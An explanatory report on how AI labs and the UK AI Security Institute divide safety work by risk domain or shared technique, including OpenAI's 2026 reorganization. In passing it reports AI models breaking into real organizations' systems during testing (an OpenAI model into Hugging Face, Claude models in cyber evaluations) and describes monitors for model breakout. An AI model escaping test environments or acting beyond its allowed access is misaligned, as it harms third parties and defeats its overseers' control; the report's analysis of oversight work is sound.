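# Organizing safety work by risk domain or by shared technique inside AI labs

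## What work has to be divided among safety teams?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to find out whether a model could help cause a disaster and to build protections against that. Labs have to decide whether to group these staff by risk domain, by technique, or by some combination. A *risk domain* is a kind of severe harm that a lab treats as one subject. Common domains are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control, which means harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions or from AI research that runs faster than people can oversee. A *technique* is a method that can serve several domains. Examples are red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model or its protections fail, and building classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block dangerous inputs or outputs.

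Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from safety frameworks, which are labs' published policies on severe risk. Each framework sets capability thresholds and commits the lab to certain measures once a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since published their own.

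### One danger from start to finish

The steps are easiest to see in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. The details may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The order of the steps is fairly common, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has much the same one. The example used here is the danger of biological weapons.

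Work starts with a *threat model*, an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help or act. OpenAI sets two thresholds for biological and chemical threats. Its main worry at the lower one, "High", is a novice with a basic technical background using a model to make a known threat. A model reaches High if it gives that person meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human.

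A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous, leaving aside any safeguards. OpenAI's biological evaluations, developed by domain experts, cover five stages from ideation to release and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Automated tests run on every model the policy covers. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by human experts, check whether the automated results can be trusted. The results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, training or computing time. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tooling it has, and still treats the score as a lower bound on what others could get the model to do.

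Someone then has to make the *threshold decision*, which is whether the model has reached a level that calls for protection. At OpenAI, the results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. Scores inform the decision but don't settle it, and reaching it can take a while. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Two weeks and several evaluations later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet it.

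A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability. For a model rated High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Before outside release, it also requires protections against misuse, which can include training the model to refuse, removing dangerous knowledge from its training data, running classifiers over its traffic, and checking users' identities.

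Testing a safeguard is a separate job from evaluating a model's capabilities, though the same people might do both. Safeguard testers measure how much effort it takes to get around the protection. OpenAI's suggested measures include red-teamers' success for a given amount of resources, the time staff need to patch a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions), and the number of accounts a red-teamer can open undetected. OpenAI used to re-run the capability evaluations on the protected model, but in 2025 it dropped that method and called it flawed. The method can miss weaknesses because a model that refuses a standard test question may still answer an attacker who rephrases it.

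*Monitoring after release* means watching how people use the model and how it behaves, and acting on the findings. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) gave this job to "platform safety teams", which also banned or restricted offenders and shared what they learned with the safety teams upstream.

In practice, the steps don't always run in that order. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), the EU's code for companies that want to show compliance with the AI Act, describes a loop in which a company that finds a risk unacceptable adds protections and then restarts the assessment from the identification of risks. Monitoring also now starts before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts the company's protections by stage and has close monitoring begin while only its own staff use the model.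 This change was partly a response to a failure during testing, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, no monitoring was running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, so an error in evaluation led to a gap in monitoring. The threshold decision may move earlier too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

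### The grid, and three ways to cut it

Every domain needs most of these steps, so the work forms a grid of domains and steps. The example entries below come mainly from OpenAI's 2025 framework. The threshold decision has no column because a leadership group usually makes it, regardless of which team ran the tests.

| | Threat model | Capability evaluation | Safeguard | Test of the safeguard | Monitoring |
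|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | A novice makes a known agent | Troubleshooting of laboratory work | Refusal training, classifiers | Expert red-teaming, jailbreak bounties | Review of flagged users, account bans |
| **Cyberattack** | Automated attacks on well-defended targets | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Classifiers, access for trusted users only | Red-teaming, attempts to open fake accounts | Review of usage patterns, account bans |
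| **Loss of control** | A model evades its developer's controls | Long tasks without human direction | Sandboxes, human approval of actions | Testers build a hostile agent and see if monitors catch it | Review of logged agent actions |

The columns on the left differ considerably from row to row. Someone who can judge a laboratory protocol is unlikely to be able to judge a software exploit. Further right, the two misuse rows start to look alike, and OpenAI published one list of misuse safeguards as examples for any of the categories it tracks. It listed protections against a misaligned model separately. The grid is also unevenly filled. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for AI self-improvement (OpenAI's nearest tracked category to loss of control) requires only security controls. Cyberattack is the only category in which a High rating requires safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI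 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also mentions this.

A *domain-owned structure* divides the grid by row. One team handles biological and chemical weapons and does most of the work on them, from threat model to safeguard, while another handles cyberattack, and so on. A *shared-technique structure* divides the grid by column, so that one team red-teams for every domain and another builds classifiers for all of them. In a *mixed structure*, which management researchers call a matrix, domain leads and technique groups work on the same task and share authority over it. The structure OpenAI outlined in February 2025 is closer to shared-technique than to domain-owned, because a preparedness team measured dangerous capabilities, research teams worked on the models' safety and robustness, and platform teams monitored the product.

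### Doing the work, answering for the risk, deciding on release

A chart of teams shows who does the work, but not who is accountable for the risk or who decides on release. Discussions of lab structure often treat these three responsibilities as one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps these roles fairly distinct. Unnamed "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft a report. A Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for implementing the policy, including making sure the work gets enough resources. The chief executive and that officer together judge whether the assessment is adequate and approve decisions based on it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, without the group if necessary. A board committee can review the decision,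 and the full board can reverse it.

Neither arrangement gives each domain a *risk owner*, a named person or team responsible for keeping, say, biological risk acceptable. Anthropic's officer is responsible for a whole policy. According to the summary in *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU code must clearly assign oversight, ownership and monitoring. A company could meet that duty under any of the three structures. It could also move every classifier builder into one shared group without changing who owns biological risk or who decides on releases.

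### A worked count

Suppose a hypothetical lab covers three domains and divides the work on each into the five steps in the table, which makes 15 jobs.

With three domain teams, each team handles one danger from start to finish. But all three use the same five methods, such as running evaluations and building safeguards, and the lab wants them to meet the same standard. Three teams form three pairs, and each pair has five methods to keep consistent, which makes 15 links. With five technique teams, each method belongs to one team, so there is nothing to reconcile, but work on each danger passes through all five teams, from threat modelling to monitoring. That takes four hand-offs per danger, or 12 for all three.

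With a fourth domain, the domain teams have 30 links to maintain (five methods for each of six pairs of domains), while the technique teams have 16 hand-offs. In general, with *d* domains and *s* steps, the domain-owned structure has *s* × *d*(*d* − 1)/2 links and the shared-technique structure has *d* × (*s* − 1) hand-offs. The number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of domains, while the number of hand-offs grows in proportion to the number of domains. With only two domains, the domain teams have fewer links (5) than the technique teams have hand-offs (8).

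Two reasonable changes to the assumptions make the two structures tie, so the count doesn't establish that labs should share techniques once they track three or more dangers. First, the domain teams could write one common standard for each method and check themselves against it rather than against each other. Each team would then have five links, for a total of 15 with three domains and 20 with four. Second, under the shared-technique structure, the monitoring team could report back to the threat modellers on each danger, as OpenAI's platform teams did with the teams upstream of them. That would add one hand-off per danger, bringing this structure's totals to 15 and 20 as well.

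Links also differ in how much work they take. Two teams might keep their methods consistent with an occasional meeting and some shared code, and revisit the matter only when somebody changes the method. A hand-off may recur with every major model and may require a biologist to explain months of work to an engineer in enough detail for the engineer to use it.

The consequences of a failed link matter even more. If the cyber team puts far less effort into elicitation than the biology team, its scores will look reassuring and the lab may miss a crossed threshold. If the people who build the biology classifier never learn which laboratory step stops most novices, they may block harmless textbook questions and let dangerous troubleshooting through. Either mistake could be worse, depending on the model and the attacker, but the count weights them equally.

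### What outsiders can learn about a lab's structure

AI labs publish almost no organization charts, and their safety frameworks list risks, thresholds and procedures but mostly leave out teams. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the EU, has a section on the allocation of responsibility for managing risk, but that section mentions only two legal entities and a board of directors. The next section lists the "Head of Safety Systems" and "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose amendments. A reader can infer that both functions had a head in May 2026, but little about what either function does. Anthropic, announcing its own compliance framework shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, likewise described risk categories, tiers and mitigations without mentioning who works on them.

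The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, is more informative about team roles than version 2. It lists the teams with which the Preparedness team had to coordinate: Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research. Version 2 attributes the evaluations to "our team". Regulators may see more than the public does, because a company that signs the EU code must describe how it allocates responsibility for risk and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. OpenAI's May 2026 document is only the public summary.

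Other sources fill some of the gap. Job postings name teams and describe their duties, often in more detail than any policy. But they only show what a lab wanted to hire for on a given date, not whether it filled the post, how large the team is, or whether anyone listens to it. Staff members' public accounts are better on how teams work together, though each person sees only part of the company. Reorganizations often first become public through press reports, but these tend to rely on unnamed staff whose position and motives readers can't check. Labs also reorganize often, so a team that was described accurately one year may not exist the next.

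## How do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs divide it?

Anthropic has published a fair amount about how it divides safety work, mostly in job postings, and this material suggests a mixed structure. Specialists in biology or cyberattacks work with engineers who build tools used across all the risk domains. Google publishes detailed thresholds for each domain but very little about the people who apply them. The evidence on Microsoft, Meta and xAI is thinner, and much of it dates from early 2025.

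### Anthropic's capability evaluations

In early 2025, the Frontier Red Team ran Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities. Robert Heaton, who worked on the team, wrote in a February recruiting post, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), that small sub-teams led research into autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each sub-team worked out how a model could cause a catastrophe in its domain and what capabilities the model would need. The sub-team then designed evaluations for those capabilities, ran large experiments with them, and built safe demonstrations for experts and officials.

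The team was also hiring engineers to design and run the evaluations for the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. These engineers worked across all the domains with "internal domain leads" and outside experts. They built the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in which the tests ran, the software that analyzed the results, and the agent tools used for elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Having a shared group do at least part of the elicitation made it easier to put similar effort into every domain.

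A later posting, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, describes much the same arrangement. It is undated but refers to the Claude 4 system card, which came out in May 2025. The engineers built tools that let domain experts quickly write and run their own evaluations. Applicants didn't need expertise in any particular danger. One sample project connected Claude to new tools to maximize its performance in a single domain, and another cut the time for an evaluation from days to minutes. So the Frontier Red Team had its own small mixed structure. Neither Heaton nor the posting explains who decided when a domain lead and an engineer disagreed about how to build a test.

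In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into the new Anthropic Institute, along with the Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams, under co-founder Jack Clark. The Institute's main job is to tell the world what Anthropic learns about the effects of powerful AI. In its announcement, Anthropic described the Frontier Red Team as testing the limits of what AI systems can do. It didn't mention the policy's evaluations, so the engineers who ran them may or may not have moved to the Institute.

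Later evidence doesn't settle this. Two job postings that describe the team's focus for 2026, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, place it in the company's Policy organization, but they are undated and may predate the Institute. The Emerging Risks scientist would focus less on acute catastrophes than on risks that grow as AI becomes part of the economy, and might, for example, build and study a business run by AI. The team's web page, *Frontier Red Team*, lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. It omits biosecurity, which had a sub-team in Heaton's account.

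The Frontier Red Team still seems to work on cyber evaluations. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* under the team's label, disclosing that Claude models had broken into three organizations' real systems during such tests. Anthropic's September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), described a search through about 481 million transcripts, including all of the team's. That suggests the team was still running models in large numbers, but not that it ran the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outside partner had built the evaluations in which the incidents happened, so Anthropic's teams don't do all of the evaluation work.

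Anthropic has not made public who now runs the policy's evaluations, and the policy mentions only internal subject matter experts. The Frontier Red Team plausibly shares cyber evaluation with Safeguards, the department that prevents misuse of Anthropic's products, and biology has plausibly moved mostly to Safeguards. The evidence is too weak to state either as fact, especially for biology, where it consists of one omission on a web page and some undated job postings.

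Other teams at Anthropic also evaluate models, but for different things. One team studies whether models behave as intended. Its web page, *Alignment*, lists "evaluation and oversight" among its jobs, including tests of whether models stay honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances. In November 2026, Anthropic's engineering team published advice on safety evaluations, *Building strong safety evaluations*, which defines them as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not its specific capabilities. The two kinds of test would give very different results for a model that can write an exploit but refuses to.

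### Domain specialists and classifier builders in Safeguards

Some Safeguards jobs cover nearly a whole row of the grid. In an undated posting, *Technical Policy Manager, Cyber Harms*, Anthropic sought a cybersecurity expert to lead a team of specialists. The manager would write threat models, design and oversee capability evaluations, set rules for acceptable use, develop stress tests of the safeguards, and study how the safeguards performed on real traffic. The posting doesn't name a department, but it lists the Frontier Red Team as a partner, so the job probably sits outside that team.

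Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), posted in August, does name Safeguards. The person hired would be responsible for the policy on who gets access to the most sensitive cyber capabilities and would deal with governments and regulators. The job requires no coding, but it does require understanding classifiers well enough to write policy about them. Anthropic therefore has at least two senior roles for cyber policy, one closer to the tests and the other closer to access and regulation.

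A third posting, Anthropic's *Cybersecurity Engineer, Safeguards*, describes a team that covers three domains rather than one. The team, called Dangerous Asymmetric Harms, handles chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, and a group of other technologies that includes drone swarms and space weapons. The engineer would mainly create and run cyber evaluations, for harms from low to catastrophic, but would also build evaluation infrastructure for the other domains and coordinate with the policy managers for CBRN and cyber.

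These duties overlap considerably with the Frontier Red Team's. Both groups build cyber tests, run them in sandboxes and try to measure how much a model helps an attacker. The overlap may be deliberate, because a second group could catch what the first missed, or because one studies the frontier of capability while the other needs tests for product rules. It could also just be duplication. Anthropic hasn't said publicly which result would count if the two groups disagreed.

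Anthropic's Safeguards ML team is organized almost entirely by shared technique rather than by risk domain. *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards*, also undated, describes a team that develops classifiers for misuse in general. The team also builds systems to catch harms that only show up over several conversations, such as coordinated cyberattacks and influence operations. It researches automated red-teaming, defends AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and works on users' wellbeing.

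Anthropic also hires by type of harm when it recruits people to prevent misuse. In July 2026, Axios reported in *Help wanted* that the company had 32 such openings, with specialties such as chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. One was for an enforcement analyst focused on radiological and nuclear harms. A spokesperson told Axios that the company names the exact harm in a title because it needs to attract the right candidates, so the titles don't necessarily show how the teams are organized. An analyst hired for nuclear expertise may work in a general enforcement team with one manager and one set of procedures.

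Together, the postings suggest how a cyber classifier gets made:

1. The cyber specialists work out how an attack would unfold and which early steps would give it away.
2. Domain staff write rules of thumb that separate prohibited requests from dual-use ones, which a criminal or a legitimate security researcher might make.
3. Specialists and threat-modelling experts from inside and outside the company prepare training data.
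4. Machine-learning engineers train the classifier, trying to make it hard to trick without blocking too many legitimate users.
5. The specialists look at its performance on real traffic and propose improvements.

The work passes between specialists and engineers several times, and each side needs to understand a fair amount about the other's job. The postings are much less clear about how the two sides share authority. Anthropic wants its cyber manager to "design and oversee" capability evaluations but to advise and collaborate on safeguards. Taken literally, this wording gives the manager control over the tests but only influence over the classifier. But job postings are loosely worded, and a respected adviser can have more power in practice than a formal owner.

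Anthropic handles loss of control differently. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by an outside security blogger, describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. Two automated monitors scan samples of internal traffic, and a further filter leaves about 50 cases a week. AI control researchers, who study how to keep untrustworthy models in check, review these by hand. So Anthropic seems to split monitoring by who might cause the harm, with enforcement staff looking at outside users and control researchers looking at the company's own agents.

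A technique carries over between risk domains more easily than a team does. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a human. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this classifier and a version modified for training environments, but doesn't name the team that built either. The tools could have come from the classifier builders in Safeguards or from the alignment researchers.

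### Reports by danger, goals by function

Anthropic publishes two regular documents about severe risk. The Risk Report covers the dangers one at a time, while the Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Both date from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a chapter for each of four threats: sabotage by a model with access to an organization's systems, automated research that moves too fast, known types of chemical or biological weapons, and new types of such weapons. Each chapter sets out the threat model, the relevant AI models, their capabilities and the protections, and ends with an overall assessment of the risk.

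Shared work doesn't fit this plan very well. The chapter on known weapons lists classifiers, monitoring, access controls, bug bounties and protection against theft of the model. But theft matters for other threats too, so Anthropic puts the details of model security in an appendix, and it does the same with the monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude. The teams it names in the report are Alignment, Societal Impacts, Safeguards and Security. These are all functions, so the chapter titles don't show how the company is organized at the top level.

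The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is still organized by threat, but commentators disagree on how many threats it covers. The security blogger counts four. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts three because it treats chemical and biological weapons as one threat. The number of risk domains at a lab can depend on how someone groups the threats, which would also change any count of the links between domain teams.

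Cyberattack shows even more clearly that chapters and teams need not match. Anthropic has a cyber policy manager, a cyber policy lead and cyber engineers in two parts of the company, yet the August report has no chapter on cyberattack. The security blogger nevertheless considers cyberattack the biggest driver of change in the document. Anthropic chose the chapters to cover threats that could be catastrophic on the largest scale, while its staff also have to deal with the attacks that users attempt today.

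The Roadmap is better evidence about departments, because in it Anthropic writes that many of its goals require people in different departments to "coordinate with each other across reporting lines". Anthropic publishes the goals partly to force that coordination. All full-time employees can read an unredacted version, so the pressure comes from inside the company as well as outside.

Most of the goals Anthropic listed in October 2026 each belong to one function. Security staff are to complete most of a long list of improvements by July 2027. Safeguards is to build a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of the company's products. Policy has two proposals to write. Alignment currently has no dated goal because Anthropic retired the previous one and is considering which goals would help most.

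One of Anthropic's goals, labeled "cross-cutting", is to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for signs of trouble. The same records could reveal theft, an employee tampering with training, or a model sabotaging research. Theft is a matter for security and sabotage by a model is a matter for alignment, so neither department could easily build the whole system alone. A lab organized by risk domain would have much the same problem, since theft, insider tampering and loss of control would probably belong to different teams.

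The Roadmap switches from functions back to specific risks (chemical and biological weapons, and automated research) in a later part that describes the protections Anthropic expects to have as models become more capable. This is probably unavoidable, because a department can plan its own work by function, but whether that work is enough depends on the particular danger.

Departments also change temporarily. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses, and the company reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic assigned these people by function rather than by risk domain. This makes sense for work like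 restricting access to models, where a product engineer's skills are useful and knowledge of pathogens doesn't help.

### Google DeepMind

Google's safety framework is organized mainly by danger. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April and has four risk domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- cyberattack;
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale;
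- machine-learning research and misalignment, which covers much the same ground as loss of control.

For each domain, Google describes scenarios and sets "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without protections. Version 3.1 added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for CBRN and misalignment. The manipulation threshold is still exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage.

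Google DeepMind divides protections more coarsely, into those against misuse and those against misalignment. The three misuse domains share one process for developing safeguards, testing them and getting approval. Misalignment has a similar process of its own, which also covers risky uses of a model inside Google. Safeguards against misuse can include user checks and jailbreak detection, while those against misalignment can include limits on what a model can do and audits of its behavior. OpenAI's 2025 framework made the same division. Both companies seem to have concluded that a protection depends more on whether the adversary is a person or the model than on what kind of weapon is involved.

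Google says very little about who does any of this. In its three-sentence governance section, it says responsibilities for risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures, but it names no team or office. Elsewhere, approval comes from "the appropriate governance function", which could be one committee or several. The allocation may well be as clear as Google claims, but an outsider can't check it.

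The best public account of Google DeepMind's safety teams comes from its own researchers and dates from 2024. They described an AGI Safety and Alignment group, which included a Frontier Safety team responsible for dangerous-capability evaluations and the safety framework. One researcher estimated that the group had 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary, not counting those working on present-day safety or on models' resistance to attack. A separate team, Gemini Safety, did much of the automated red-teaming, in which one AI system searches for inputs that make another fail. Google uses Gemini models in many products, so this shared technique served much of the company.

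None of those teams was named after a risk domain. The main division was between research on future systems and safety work on current products, though some projects could have belonged to either team. The researcher favored keeping the two partly separate because most of the work of making a product safe has little to do with the problems of much more capable AI, and a group that did only practical work might do its research about ten times more slowly. The researcher still considered some practical work worthwhile, because it exposes problems nobody had thought of and because researchers will eventually have to put their ideas into use.

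This division differs from both main structures, and it could hide a gap or an overlap that a grid of domains and techniques wouldn't show. For example, the product team might consider a safeguard for next year's model to be research, while the researchers consider it product work. But the account is more than two years old. The research group had grown by 39% in the year before it and grew by another 37% in part of 2024, so the boundaries have probably moved since.

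### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's AI Red Team, founded in 2018, is the clearest example of a central technique team. It tests products from across the company. In a January 2025 paper, members of the team drew lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. They used automated tools to test more widely, and consulted specialists in fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN when they couldn't judge a model's answers themselves. A common method is an obvious way to organize work across so many products. The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework on severe risk, however, sorted dangers by domain: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. The red team's paper doesn't establish who was responsible for the evaluations under that framework.

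The February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covered two risk domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks. Meta started from the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the scenarios that could lead to them. Internal and outside experts were to help with the threat modelling. The framework is organized by risk domain, but Meta could implement it with domain teams, technique teams or a single small group.

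In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI proposed a risk owner for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. That would make it unusually explicit about domains. But in August 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recalled in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Elon Musk had said xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. Mowshowitz thought this was a terrible idea, if true. The remark is second-hand, and it doesn't strictly contradict the draft, since three people could each own a risk without having a department. They would then depend on colleagues with other priorities for nearly all of the work.

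### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several labs, has been more open about how it groups its research. Its 2025 research agenda covered particular dangers, including cyber misuse, chemical and biological science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. It also covered work that applies to all of them, including the science of evaluation, safeguard testing, control and alignment.

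Because the institute is outside the labs, its domain specialists can give the same test to competing labs' unreleased or unprotected models, which a lab's own team usually can't do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, for example, describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 on several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A cyber team that tests many labs' models can learn which results are specific to one of them.

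The institute is a limited model for labs, though, because it doesn't sell a chatbot, run classifiers over millions of conversations or decide when a company releases a model. Its safeguards researchers attack protections that others have built, so they don't have to agree with a cyber team on what to block and then keep the system running. The institute shows that domain groups and general groups can coexist in an organization devoted to testing, but the harder hand-offs, between the people who understand a danger and the people who run the product, mostly happen inside the labs.

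### Who appears to own what

The table gives the most likely owner of three kinds of work at each organization. "Not named" means the source listed doesn't identify a team. The OpenAI row describes the company before its changes in 2026.

| Organization | Capability evaluations | Red-teaming | Classifiers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Frontier Red Team in 2025; current owner not public, with Safeguards also running cyber tests | Frontier Red Team for capabilities; Safeguards ML for research on automated attacks | Safeguards ML, with advice from domain specialists | Heaton, February 2025; job postings from Anthropic and Anthropic, undated |
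| **Google DeepMind** | Frontier Safety | Gemini Safety, for much of the automated work | Not named | Researchers' public accounts, 2024; the April 2026 framework from Google names no teams |
| **Microsoft** | Not named | Central AI Red Team | Not named | Red team's paper, January 2025 |
| **Meta** | Not named | Not named | Not named | *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 |
| **xAI** | Not named; draft proposed a risk owner for each domain | Not named | Not named | Draft framework, February 2025; Musk's remark, recalled by thezvi, August 2026 |
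| **OpenAI** | Preparedness team | Not named | Not named; platform safety teams did the monitoring | Update on voluntary commitments, February 2025 |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Domain groups | Safeguards group, which tests labs' protections | None of its own to run | Research agenda, 2025 |

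## What did OpenAI change in 2026?

For almost three years, one OpenAI team, Preparedness, tested its models for catastrophic capabilities in every risk domain the company tracked. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. By mid-August, it had separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. The *Financial Times* had also reported by then that Preparedness no longer existed, which OpenAI denied. This is probably the clearest recent case of a lab moving toward organizing safety work by risk domain, but the public evidence consists of a few company statements and press reports, several of them second-hand.

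### Preparedness before the changes

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in 2023, in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit. It wrote that the team would drive work on a new policy for catastrophic risk, including the necessary research and monitoring.

The second version of that policy, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI keeps a separate list of "Research Categories" for other capabilities. It announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 but doesn't appear to have produced a third version by early December.

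OpenAI's job postings suggest that Preparedness was itself a small mixed structure, with specialist roles in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement alongside work that spanned all three, such as threat modelling, setting targets for mitigations and updating the framework. A job in biosafety red-teaming was in another department, Intelligence and Investigations, and platform safety teams did the monitoring. So even before 2026, OpenAI's work on biological risk was spread across several departments.

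The team's head had stepped down in April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, and OpenAI consolidated governance of the work under its Safety Advisory Group. The company published the second version of the framework shortly after Obsolete asked it for comment. That December, it was advertising for a new head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

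### July: safety teams move under research

The first of the summer's changes became public on July 10, when Wired reported on a staff memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* summarizes the report. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

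Heidecke's department had covered both preparedness evaluations and model alignment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The move therefore changed who Preparedness reported to but didn't by itself break up the team.

Chen's main explanation was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This is plausible, since more models mean more hand-offs between teams, with less time for each. But the quoted passages don't show whether these problems were among the safety teams or between them and the researchers training the models. Putting safety and research under Glaese would help much more with problems between the two than with, for example, a disagreement between biology specialists and classifier engineers who already worked in the same department.

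### August: did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* both summarize the report. On August 18, TNW added OpenAI's denial above its article, left the rest unchanged, and admitted that it should have asked for comment first.

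| Question | *Financial Times*, as relayed by TNW and CTech | OpenAI's reply to TNW |
|---|---|---|
| Does Preparedness still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| Who is responsible for each domain? | Senior staff in existing teams, with different owners for biology and cyber | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
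| To whom do they report? | Not stated | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |
| Who does the work that spans domains? | Not stated | Not stated |

Both sides agree that different senior people now lead on different dangers, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. The disagreement may be partly about wording. Suppose the three leaders used to report to a head of Preparedness, who reported to the head of safety systems, and now report directly to Jain. OpenAI could then truthfully say that all the specialists were still there, while a member of the team could truthfully say that it was gone. The practical difference would be that the domains are now overseen together one level higher up, by an executive with many other duties.

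What happened to the team's head fits this reading but doesn't prove it. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness. According to TNW, Scandinaro is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that recursively improves itself. Scandinaro could be the self-improvement leader OpenAI mentioned, but the company didn't name its three leaders. It also didn't say whether anyone still had the title of Head of Preparedness, which appeared in its May 2026 governance framework.

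Where the leaders sit in the organization matters more. TNW originally wrote that decisions about critical thresholds now rested with senior people inside the teams shipping the product. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply, because someone who reports to the head of safety isn't, at least on paper, part of a product team. OpenAI's statement is the better evidence here because it is specific, while the newspaper's reported wording, "existing teams", could equally mean safety teams or product teams.

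The three leaders' domains match the framework's Tracked Categories but not the list in the May governance framework. That list includes harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI mentioned no leader, and loss of control, which is broader than self-improvement. Not having a leader for manipulation may be harmless. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better answer to many such risks than testing beforehand, so a specialist in evaluations might have little to do.

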